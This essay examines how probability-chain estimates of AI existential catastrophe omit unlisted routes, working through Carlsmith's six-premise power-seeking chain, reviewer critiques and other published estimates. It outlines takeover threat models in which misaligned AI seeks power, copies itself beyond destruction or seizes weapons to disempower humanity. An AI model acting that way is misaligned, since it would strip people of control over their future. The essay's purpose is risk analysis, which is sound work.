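# Unlisted routes in probability estimates of AI catastrophe

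## What a probability chain measures and what it leaves out

Many estimates of the risk from advanced AI are probability chains. The author lists a series of steps that would end in disaster, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities together. This method is appealing because a reader who disagrees can change the number for a particular step. But the result covers only the route to disaster that the steps describe, the named route. It leaves out unlisted routes, which are other ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects that the author omitted or never thought of.

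The disaster in question is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which *Existential Risk* repeats, also includes both. A definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because people could survive and still lose most of what the future could have held. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world.

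### Multiplying along one branch

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that B happens. Move the division to the other side and it becomes a rule for finding the probability of both: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). The same move works for any number of events, so for three steps

P(A1 and A2 and A3) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1 and A2).

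This is the chain rule, which doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps.

Here is a toy chain, with invented numbers:

1. By some date, developers build an AI system that can outplan the best humans: 0.5.
2. Given step 1, such a system tries to take power that its developers never meant it to have: 0.4.
3. Given steps 1 and 2, the attempt succeeds, and the result is an existential catastrophe: 0.3.

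The product is 0.06, or 6%. If there were a thousand equally likely futures, developers would build the system in 500 of them. It would try to take power in 200 of those 500 and succeed in 60 of those 200.

The word "given" matters because multiplying unconditional probabilities counts the unlikelihood of the early steps again at every later one. Across all thousand futures, step 2 happens in only 200, so its unconditional probability is 0.2, and step 3's is 0.06. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 by 0.06 gives 0.6%, a tenth of the correct 6%.

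An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the rule shows the calculation as a tree. Each event is a fork, with one branch where it happens and one where it doesn't, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the leaf at its end. This works for any leaf, including the lecture's example in which only the second of three events happens. A probability chain is the same calculation for the one leaf where every event happens.

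### The rest of the tree

Call the catastrophe E, and let C stand for "all the steps are true". Every future in which E happens is either one where C holds or one where it doesn't, so

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The last step of the toy chain includes the catastrophe, so P(E and C) equals the product, 6%. The second term is the residual, the total probability of catastrophe by all unlisted routes.

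Let E be an existential catastrophe caused by AI. In the example of a thousand futures, the residual comes from the 940 outside the 60. In 500 of them nobody builds the system, in 300 it exists but never tries to take power, and in 140 it tries but doesn't bring about the outcome in step 3. Suppose E still occurs in 10 of the 500, 12 of the 300 and 8 of the 140. Then the residual is 30 in a thousand, or 3%, and the total risk is 9%. The rate of catastrophe within the 940 is only about one in thirty, yet the residual is half as large as the product. The residual will often be relatively large when the product is small, because a smaller product leaves more futures outside the chain, and a low rate of catastrophe across many futures can add up.

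Since a probability can't be negative, P(E) is at least as large as P(E and C). The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, but only if the inputs are right. If the true value for step 2 were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the product would fall to 1.5%, and adding a residual of 3% would bring the total to 4.5%, less than the original estimate of 6%. The inequality shows that a correct calculation for one route can't exceed the correct total, not that a published number is too low.

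The bound also requires that C guarantee E. If a chain ends with humans alive but permanently out of power, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe, as defined above, but not on the probability of extinction. If the chain stops at 2070 and E has no deadline, the residual also includes every later catastrophe.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which several conditions together cause the disaster, so the disaster can be no more probable than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely one. The conjunctive upper limit applies to the whole risk only if every step is necessary, in which case no route is missing, the residual is zero and the product is exact. People switch without noticing between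 treating a chain as the only route to catastrophe and treating it as one of several. The EA Forum entry describes the best-known chain about AI as one whose six conditions must all be true for the catastrophe to occur, whereas the paper that proposed the chain, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), calls its estimate a lower bound.

An author can leave out the residual if the estimate is presented as covering only the listed route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the same partition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, except that C stands for one specified civilisation-scale catastrophe instead of the toy chain's list of steps. Their second term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control with no great disaster along the way, and they hold that nobody may omit it without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. That is correct for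 anyone reporting the total risk, but an author who writes "I put 6% on this route" has made no claim about other routes. If she uses the same arithmetic to write "the risk from AI is 6%", she has set the residual to zero, whether or not she meant to. Readers can make the same error by quoting the number without the sentence that limited it.

### Means, variants and sources

Unlisted routes come in different kinds, and they need different repairs.

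An unlisted means is a method the author didn't describe by which a cause she did describe could bring about the catastrophe. For example, she may have pictured the system in step 3 taking control by hacking, when it could instead earn a fortune in ordinary trade and buy the influence it needs. The wording of step 3 determines whether the chain covers this method. If step 3 is "takes control by hacking", its probability might be 0.1 and the product 2%. The other four percentage points then move into the residual, and the total is still 9%. If step 3 is "takes control by any method", the 0.3 already includes the trading system, and an extra allowance for "methods nobody has thought of" would count it twice.

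A broadly worded step covers every method, but its probability may reflect only some of them. If an author was thinking only of hacking when she chose the figure, it is too low for the step as worded. She should raise that figure, since adding a separate "other routes" term at the end would only hide where the error was.

An unlisted variant is a catastrophe of the kind the chain describes that happens even though one of the steps is false. The toy chain is about misaligned AI, meaning systems with objectives their designers didn't intend. Step 1 is false if no single system can ever outplan the best humans, but misaligned AI could still cause the catastrophe if thousands of weaker systems together came to run the armies and power grids and couldn't be dislodged. Step 3 is false if a system's attempt to take power fails, but the fight to stop it could set off a nuclear war from which civilisation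 never recovers. Rewording a step can sometimes bring a variant into the chain, but the new step is vaguer and its probability is harder to estimate.

An unlisted source is a different kind of cause. For example, a government might use obedient AI to make its own rule permanent. That AI is not misaligned with its designers' intentions, so the toy chain's second step could not be reworded to cover this case without changing its subject. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. They treat organisational failure and competitive deployment as further starting points, and they warn that these can interact. If competition leads a company to release a misaligned system too early, and that system takes over, the toy chain already includes that outcome, so adding a separate figure for "competition" would count some futures twice.

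Whether a missing source belongs in the residual depends on how E is defined. An estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI has to include the variants but can leave government misuse to another estimate, while an estimate of any kind of AI catastrophe has to include both. A lot of the apparent disagreement about how much a chain omits could come from people estimating different events.

### Left out on purpose, or never thought of

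Some routes are missing from an estimate because its author knew about them and left them out, and others because nobody has thought of them.

Nuclear engineers have long worked with this distinction. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to model the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident at a power plant, and they too worry that the model is missing some sequences. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this completeness uncertainty and divides it into a known and an unknown part. The known part covers omissions such as earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Analysts may leave these out because they lack an accepted method or the resources, or because they believe the contribution to risk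 is negligible.

Under the guidance, analysts can handle a known omission by extending the model or by doing a bounding analysis, in which they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the missing item and check whether it could matter even then. Someone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe can do something similar with government misuse by describing it, arguing for the highest probability they find credible, and reporting how much that would change the total. The bound may be poor, since they have far less information than a reactor engineer, but critics can at least challenge it.

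None of this works for a route nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding applies only to sources of incompleteness that people know exist, and they leave the unknown ones to other protections, such as safety margins. But a safety margin is a feature of a plant or a decision, and it doesn't supply the probability of the unknown routes, which an estimate of total risk still needs.

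In practice, the distinction between known and unknown omissions is less clear than this suggests. Right after introducing the known kind, the guidance gives the example of phenomena that analysts omit because nobody has recognised that they might exist, which sounds a lot like the unknown kind. Many routes are also unknown to one author but familiar to another. A few hours of reading would turn those into known omissions, leaving the more difficult problem of routes that are still unknown after the reading.

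### Arguing from a default

Some people think the difficulty lies in the form of the chain, and that it's better not to start from a list of steps. A default-presumption argument instead starts from a general reason to expect catastrophe. Anyone who expects a different outcome then has to give specific reasons for it.

The second-species argument is a prominent example. *AGI safety from first principles* presents a version in which humans would build autonomous agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals misaligned by default. This argument doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen, so it can't leave out a particular route, which seems like an advantage over a chain with an empty residual. But it doesn't give the unknown routes their own probability either. They are included in the presumption along with everything else, so it's hard for a critic to tell how much of the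 final number depends on them or what evidence would reduce it. It is still unsettled whether this is a more honest way to count unknown routes than a chain, or only a looser one.

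## Checking a chain for missing routes: Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a six-premise chain that gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070. His report is a good test case because he is unusually open about which routes the estimate leaves out and explains his reasons for each premise, so readers can check whether his allowance for missing routes is big enough.

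The check has five steps:

1. Write down the event and its deadline.
2. Take the premises in order, suppose each in turn is the first false one, and work out how probable that is.
3. In each of those cases, ask whether the event could still happen, and how.
4. List the causes the author excluded on purpose.
5. Find any allowance the author made for missing routes, and compare it with the answers from step 3.

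The word "first" in step 2 prevents double counting. If the incentives to build a system are weak and the system never does any damage, that future counts only under weak incentives, because weak incentives come earlier in the chain. So the cases don't overlap, and together with the case where every premise holds, they cover every possible future.

### The event and the premises

Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking by 2070. Misaligned power-seeking means that AI systems gain or keep power in ways their designers didn't intend, because of problems with their objectives.

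The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans using a model of the world that is fairly accurate about the effects of gaining power over people.

The table lists each premise by a short name, with Carlsmith's 2021 credence in it (his subjective probability, assuming the earlier premises are true) and the probability that it is the first false premise.

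| Premise | Credence | First to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| Damage: some deployed systems do seek power this way, with a high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 7.3% |
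| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The credences multiply to 5.1%. Each figure in the last column is the product of the credences above that premise and the probability that the premise is false. The difficulty premise, for example, gets 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31.2%. The column adds up to 94.9%, the probability that at least one premise is false.

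Carlsmith describes the event slightly differently in two places. In his introduction, 5% is the chance of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. After multiplying the premises' probabilities, he gives the same 5% as the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070, which would also include scenarios in which not all six premises are true. He corrects for this in the next sentence.

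In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new credences for the premises, so we can't use it to recalculate the last column. It's also unclear what the new estimate covers. In the introduction he gives it as an update to the figure for the six-premise scenarios, but in the final section he calls it his "overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. If it is the overall probability, it presumably already includes the missing routes, and adding an allowance for them would count them twice. The rest of the check uses the 2021 numbers.

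### What could still go wrong in each case

**No feasible APS systems (35%).** This premise is false if AI doesn't become capable enough, if capable systems don't plan or lack strategic awareness, or if they cost too much. Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that systems that don't qualify as APS might still seek power. But much of this 35% must consist of futures where AI progress is slow, and in those futures the risk before 2070 is close to zero.

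Carlsmith defends the premise further in his replies to a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The replies are published within the review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith argues that strategic awareness is pretty crucial to the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power, which is that power helps with almost any objective. A system that doesn't understand what power would do for it has no such reason to seek it. That seems right for a single system, but less obviously right for thousands of narrower systems that together run an economy.

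**Weak incentives (13%).** Carlsmith doubts that incentives will be strong mainly because collections of specialised systems could do the work, leaving little need for APS systems. Someone might still build one, for instance out of scientific curiosity, as he suggests. Far fewer people would be trying than if incentives were strong, so the risk should be much lower, though not zero, because one system that gets out of control could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

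**Aligning the systems isn't much harder (31.2%).** This case matters most for the residual, and it covers very different futures. Safe systems may be easy to build, or harder to build but not *much* harder. They may also be hard to build while the dangerous ones look so dangerous that nobody wants to deploy them.

Catastrophe could follow in any of these cases. Carlsmith's own example is unintentional deployment, where a system gets loose even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. His replies to Soares add cases where "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". He also explains his credence in the damage premise by saying that developers differ widely in caution and that he is pessimistic about international coordination. Both concerns apply even if the difficulty premise is false. If safe systems take only a little extra work, most developers will do it, but catastrophe only requires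 some of them to skip it.

**No high-impact power-seeking (7.3%).** There are very few missing routes to find here, because a catastrophe of Carlsmith's kind involves a takeover of the world, which is itself a high-impact event and would almost always make the damage premise true. The exceptions would be strange cases, such as systems gaining control so smoothly that nobody ever counts the result as damage.

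**Damage without disempowerment (8.1%).** In these futures, misaligned systems have done something like a trillion dollars of damage but haven't permanently disempowered nearly everyone. In one example Carlsmith describes, humans might agree to share power with a system that had made too many copies of itself for them to destroy, or had gained control of weapons that would make continued fighting ruinous. He calls such a situation quite dire and doubts that it would be stable. If humans lost the rest of their power before 2070, the disempowerment premise would be true, and if they lost it later, the catastrophe would come too late to count. The remaining missing route is a war with the systems that permanently wrecks civilisation without leaving anyone in charge.

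**Disempowerment that turns out fine (0.3%).** If AI systems permanently took power and the future went well anyway, they would be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe too. The probability of this case is also too small to affect the total.

These cases all leave aside the method by which AI might take over. The disempowerment premise covers every method, so its 40% should include those nobody has imagined, which could be important. In one of his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that excluding nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking makes takeover stories harder to tell, but that things people can't currently think of are "plausibly the biggest by far" among the worrying possibilities. A reader who put 20% on disempowerment because the familiar takeover stories seemed weak may have left no room for unfamiliar ones.

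### The exclusions and the allowance

Carlsmith calls his 5% estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking catastrophes before 2070. He says he would probably raise it, "maybe by a percentage point or two", to account for those that don't fit all the premises. He says this increase excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

So the allowance covers only unlisted variants. Carlsmith gives two examples of what it still excludes: AI empowering the wrong human actors, and misaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

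Carlsmith does argue for setting aside harm from systems that don't seek power. The harm such a system can do is limited by the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they wouldn't correct the problem in time. He offers no comparable argument for excluding human misuse, since it isn't his subject. His deadline also excludes any catastrophe that comes after it, and he says later dates would raise his estimates.

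Qualifications like these can get lost when other people summarise an estimate. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, keeps the lower bound but drops the "maybe" from the allowance, giving it as "another couple of percentage points". He is more careful with his own estimate, initially 3% and later about 4%, which he describes as the chance of catastrophe by 2070 *through the argument in this post*.

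### Is a point or two enough?

Carlsmith calls the allowance for missing routes especially unprincipled and says small differences are in the noise anyway. When he put low and high values into the chain, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, which supports his point about noise. Still, an allowance of one or two percentage points raises the 5.1% product by roughly 20 to 40%, and it implies a specific probability of catastrophe in the futures outside the chain.

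Those futures have a total probability of 94.9%. If they contribute one percentage point of risk, the average probability of a power-seeking catastrophe across them is about 1.1%. If they contribute two, it is about 2.1%. These averages include the 35% of futures without feasible APS systems. If the risk there is zero, the average over the rest is between 1.7% and 3.3%.

The next table tries two sets of rates. The rates are invented, and their purpose is to show which ones matter.

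| First false premise | Probability | Lower guess | Points added | Higher guess | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 35% | 0.2% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.35 |
| Incentives | 13% | 2% | 0.26 | 5% | 0.65 |
| Difficulty | 31.2% | 2% | 0.62 | 8% | 2.50 |
| Damage | 7.3% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.15 |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | 3% | 0.24 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 94.9% | | 1.2 | | 4.5 |

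The lower guesses fall within Carlsmith's range. The higher ones nearly double his estimate, to 9.6%, even though no single rate is above 10%. More than half of the difference comes from the difficulty premise, so its rate is the most important one to debate.

Carlsmith's own credences help to judge the allowance. They imply that the chance of catastrophe when the difficulty premise is true is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Suppose the whole allowance came from futures where the premise is false. An allowance of two percentage points would then imply a 6.4% risk in those futures, about a quarter of the risk when the premise is true. One percentage point would imply 3.2%, about an eighth. The actual rates must be lower, because the other cases account for some of the allowance.

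Carlsmith might accept this, since he says he'd feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more premises were false. Two points looks defensible on that basis. One point is harder to reconcile with his view that developers vary in caution and coordinate badly. If only 5% of the futures with huge AI damage, which make up 8.1% of all futures, ended in catastrophe, they would account for 0.4 of that point.

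An allowance stated in percentage points also becomes outdated when the premises change. Carlsmith invites readers to use their own forecast of feasibility. Someone who raises it from 65% to 95% and leaves the other credences alone gets a product of 7.5%. But this also moves 30 points of probability out of the safest case, mostly into riskier cases outside the chain. At the table's rates, the residual grows from 1.2 to 1.7 points on the lower guesses and from 4.5 to 6.0 on the higher ones.

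You can also run the check backwards. Suppose you learned that a power-seeking catastrophe had happened by 2070. How likely is it that all six premises were true? If that probability is *s*, the total risk is the product of the six premises' probabilities divided by *s*. An allowance of one percentage point for missing routes corresponds to an *s* of 84%, and two points to 72%. With those allowances, Carlsmith would expect between one in six and a little over one in four of these catastrophes to happen with at least one premise false.

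Carlsmith takes this view in his replies to Soares. He says that basically any story of this kind implies the damage, disempowerment and catastrophe premises, and that the feasibility premise is fairly minimal. The chain misses cases with weak incentives or easy alignment, but he doesn't feel that these come close to making up more than half of the risk. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the report. If half of the risk did lie outside the chain, the residual would be 5.1 points rather than one or two, and the average probability of catastrophe outside the chain would be 5.4%. Someone could accept his whole reply and still think the true probability was close to 10%.

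Running the check backwards can also mislead. If a reader gives each of the six premises a 90% probability, given a catastrophe and the earlier premises, the share of catastrophes that satisfy all six is only about 53%. A premise that is part of the definition of the catastrophe should get a probability very near 100%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that chains like this one generally give probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had broken Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and underestimated his chances. Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of the fallacy in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and then argues with it.

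Yudkowsky's diagnosis has three parts. People multiply absolute probabilities when they should use conditional ones, and even those who know this don't adjust their estimates enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. People also forget alternatives, so they treat every listed stage as necessary when there may be more than one route to the outcome. And they tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero.

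Forgetting alternatives is the only one of these mistakes that involves missing routes. The others are errors in the credences and should be corrected there. Yudkowsky didn't think forgotten alternatives played a critical role in Silver's case, though he said he'd often seen them elsewhere. So Silver's case, the famous example of the fallacy, is not evidence that chains have large residuals.

Kaufman had a personal stake in this because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman's chain assumed that revival would mean scanning the frozen brain and running it on a computer. He replied that he had used conditional probabilities and saw one main path with no significant alternatives. He put physical revival, the obvious other route, below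 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic, and he thought more exotic routes were even less likely.

This is a good but incomplete reply. Kaufman names the alternatives and puts numbers on them, and if those numbers are right, the known part of his residual is tiny. But he does not account for ways of reviving people that nobody has thought of, which is a real gap for a technology that might be centuries away.

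He also points out that businesses routinely use chains to estimate what share of potential customers will buy, and that these estimates are fairly accurate. This is decent evidence for breaking a problem into steps, but weak evidence that missing routes generally have little probability, because a company has data on each step and can often design the process so that customers have no other way to buy.

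Catch-all terms can also introduce errors. An earlier version of Kaufman's estimate had so many "other" categories that his probability of failure for other reasons reached 75%. He considered this a mistake and fixed it.

One forum writer argued in 2023 that chains do give systematically low answers, but that people attribute too much of this to missing routes. The number of ways for some premises to be false grows exponentially with the number of premises, but these combinations can have very little total probability if the conclusion more or less implies the premises. He thought this was largely so for Carlsmith's chain. He argued that the bigger error is underestimating how closely the premises are correlated. If alignment is hard because AI abilities jump suddenly, the same jumps make a takeover harder to stop, so credences in both premises should rise together.

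As evidence, he found that the credences different reviewers had given to Carlsmith's premises were mostly positively correlated, but he warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. The argument doesn't depend on this result, because it rests on whether a catastrophe implies the premises. He allowed one exception, the difficulty premise, because each AI system could be aligned while a large network of them took control from humans. That exception falls in the 31.2% case, where the residual was already hardest to estimate.

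Carlsmith lists among his method's possible biases that a conclusion can be true even when some of the premises are false, and he grants that this applies to him. He replies that the alternatives have problems too. An argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can make it easy to miss how many things have to go a certain way. In the exchange with Soares, he gives the example of getting hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several separate things to happen, so it makes sense to break it up.

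As a cross-check, his report includes a shorter chain that drops the incentives premise and merges the last three into one. This should work as a small test for missing routes. The shorter chain covers everything the longer one does, plus the catastrophes that happen despite weak incentives, so its product can't be smaller. But Carlsmith's credences for it are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, about half a point below the original. Both figures round to 5%, and he never claimed more precision than that. His rounding is about as large as the difference the test is meant to detect, so the agreement between the two versions is little evidence on whether one or two points is right.

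### Two reviewers who wanted a higher number

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report, and superforecasters later worked through the same premises. Two of the reviewers, Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland, thought that the report's 5% estimate was much too low and that some routes were missing.

Soares put 85%, 95% and 95% on the three premises of the shorter chain, which gives 77%. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because he saw more risk in scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios he meant, they were mostly unintentional deployments, according to a summary of his reply, plus a general category of weird and surprising violations of some clause in the conditions. The last category allows for variants nobody has described, though he didn't give it a number.

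Missing routes can't explain much of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. They used the same three premises, but Carlsmith got 4.6% and Soares got 77%, so more than 70 points of disagreement are inside the chain. Soares expected powerful AI sooner. He also thought society would waste any warnings, and he doubted there would be many, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone. If he is right, Carlsmith should raise his credences in the premises. Soares has little room for a residual, since his chain leaves only 23% of futures outside it, and 15 of those 23 points come from futures where nobody can build the systems by 2070.

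Soares mostly criticises the method for encouraging middling credences. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain at every step will drift towards a half each time, so *n* steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also tried the six-premise version himself and got 69%, eight points lower than with three premises. He blamed the fallacy for the drop. A missing route can't explain it, because he had given the incentives premise 100%, so the two versions should have described the same set of futures.

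Soares wanted to see survival broken into necessary steps as well. For example, he said humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said weren't his own numbers, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if a not-very-competent research community solved an easy version of the problem. The objection about missing routes therefore also applies to a chain that leads to safety.

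Lifland's credences were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He objected that the premises leave out some scenarios, including the deployment of systems that don't even look attractive to deploy. He also worried that the chain leads people to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which *no* developer ever deploys such a system. He thought very high credences might be correct when there are many developers, but that people are reluctant to give them because such numbers feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in too much else, including human misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

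Unlike Soares, Lifland estimated the total risk, giving a 35 to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, whether or not it fitted the six premises. That leaves 5 to 10 points for everything outside his chain. Spread over the 70% of futures where the chain doesn't hold, this is an average risk of about 7 to 14%, compared with the 1 to 2% implied by Carlsmith's allowance. Some of the gap arises because Lifland's figure includes human misuse and Carlsmith's doesn't, but we can't tell how much without a separate number for misuse.

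The two allowances are almost the same size relative to the probabilities Lifland and Carlsmith get by multiplying their premises. Lifland adds between a sixth and a third to his 30%, and Carlsmith adds between a fifth and two fifths to his 5%. A rule of thumb such as "add a third for missing routes" would therefore suit either of them, but it would commit Lifland to thinking that the futures outside his chain are several times as dangerous as Carlsmith thinks the futures outside his own are.

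## How other published estimates treat routes they do not name

Carlsmith and Lifland both estimate the probability of catastrophes that their premises do not cover. Most authors give no such estimate, and those who do can mean very different things by it.

Authors commonly treat unlisted routes in four ways. Some assign a single probability to all the routes not on their list. Some warn that the list is incomplete without saying how much that matters. Some define the event narrowly enough to exclude the missing routes, and others don't mention them at all.

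The works compared here had different aims. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) listed threats to humanity's future from any cause, and Toby Ord put probabilities on a similar list in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, broke down his views on how the future could go wrong once powerful AI exists. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* repeats his figures. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to him at length on the EA Forum.

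Three other recent works give no probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a path to harm for each of six risks. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) sorts bad outcomes into five families. Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk in symbols.

| Author | Event and date | Routes named | Allowance for other routes | Left outside |
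|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Existential disaster from any cause, no date: at least 25% | 19 threats in four categories | A catch-all in each category, no number | Hazards he thought too unlikely, such as supernovae |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years: about 1 in 6 | Unaligned AI (1 in 10), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and others | Unforeseen human-made risks, 1 in 30; other human-made risks, 1 in 50 | Anything after 100 years |
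| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI: 46% | AI takeover, 22%; other extinction, 9% | The remaining 15% | Anything after the 10 years |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, no deadline: 2.6% | One chain of five stages | None | Misuse, at about 8% |
| Chin | Widespread, severe harm, such as several million deaths; no date | Six risks | A caveat, no number | Probabilities of any kind |
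| Barak | AI goes very badly for the US or humanity in the next decade or so | Four families of scenarios | A fifth family as a catch-all, no number, but his best guess for a bad outcome | Later outcomes |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment; date left to the user | One specified catastrophe | A symbol, no number | Probabilities of any kind |

Each row covers a different event, so readers cannot rank these authors by how worried they are or directly compare their allowances for unlisted routes. For example, Ord's total includes government misuse of AI, but the 2.6% does not.

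### Terms with a number

Of the other estimates, only Ord's and Christiano's give figures for routes they don't name. Ord and Christiano guessed each probability directly rather than multiplying a chain of probabilities, which makes it easy to add an entry for unnamed routes. Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" is unusual because it accompanies an estimate built from such a chain.

Ord has two entries for unlisted risks where most authors would have one. He gives 1 in 50 to other human-made risks that don't get their own row, and 1 in 30 to risks nobody has foreseen. Nuclear engineers also distinguish known from unknown omissions, but they don't usually assign a probability to the unknown ones. Together, Ord's two entries come to about 5.3%, roughly half of what he gives unaligned AI.

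Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks covers every technology people might invent, and the table doesn't show how much of it involves AI, so it can't simply be reused as an AI estimate. The table also doesn't show how much of the 10% for unaligned AI comes from routes Ord could have described. That 10% is a direct guess about a whole cause, so it should already include the unlisted means and variants. Adding a share of the 1 in 30 to it would risk counting them twice.

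Christiano's breakdown is more useful for judging a chain, because all of it concerns the period after people build powerful AI, which he defines as AI that makes human labour obsolete. His 22% for AI takeover includes 15% for takeover by the AI that humans build. The other 7% is for cases where that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. Another 9% is for extinction without takeover, for instance through more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15 points of his 46% total are for losing the future in some other way, such as humanity going crazy in some sense.

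Suppose someone wrote a chain only for takeover by AI that humans build, got 15%, and reported it as the chance of losing the future. On Christiano's numbers, that estimate would miss 31 percentage points, about twice what it counted. Only 7 of the 31 come from an unlisted variant, takeover by a later AI. The other 24 come from catastrophes without a takeover, which are mostly unlisted sources. An allowance like Carlsmith's, which covers only variants, is adequate for his narrower question but would leave out most of those 31 points in an estimate of the total.

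Christiano told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% for takeover was really related to his day job. He had thought about the rest in passing. The 24 points are therefore weak grounds for tripling anyone's estimate, though they do justify looking closely at unlisted sources.

### Catch-alls and caveats without a number

Bostrom includes an entry called "Something unforeseen" in each of his four categories of risk: sudden extinction ("bangs"), a permanent block on humanity's progress ("crunches"), a future with only a sliver of what was possible ("shrieks"), and a slow loss of everything people value ("whimpers"). He thought it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined every significant risk.

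Bostrom gave these entries no probability, but he ranked the bangs roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction. The unforeseen comes seventh of eleven, below badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens but above asteroids and natural disease. If the entries don't overlap, the seventh most probable can't make up more than a seventh of their total. He put the probability of existential disaster at 25% or more. If it were exactly 25%, and all of it came from bangs, the unforeseen kind would account for at most 3.6%. A higher total would raise that limit, and he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, so the figure is only a rough guide to what he believed in 2002.

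Bostrom also separated unforeseen hazards from those he had considered and rejected. Right after the catch-all, he names the ones he left out because they seemed too unlikely to end the world, including solar flares, supernovae and supervolcanoes. Readers can therefore challenge each omission.

He suggests that lists might miss some routes more than others because people may judge what is plausible partly by films and novels, which favour dramatic stories. If so, dull routes will get too little probability, and some may never make the list. An author who has described a robot uprising in detail and given one line to institutional decay might check whether the difference reflects the evidence or the appeal of the story.

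Barak's catch-all is much bigger. His four named families are catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries. The catch-all is a fifth family, a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and no single one is to blame. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI turns out badly, this is how it will happen.

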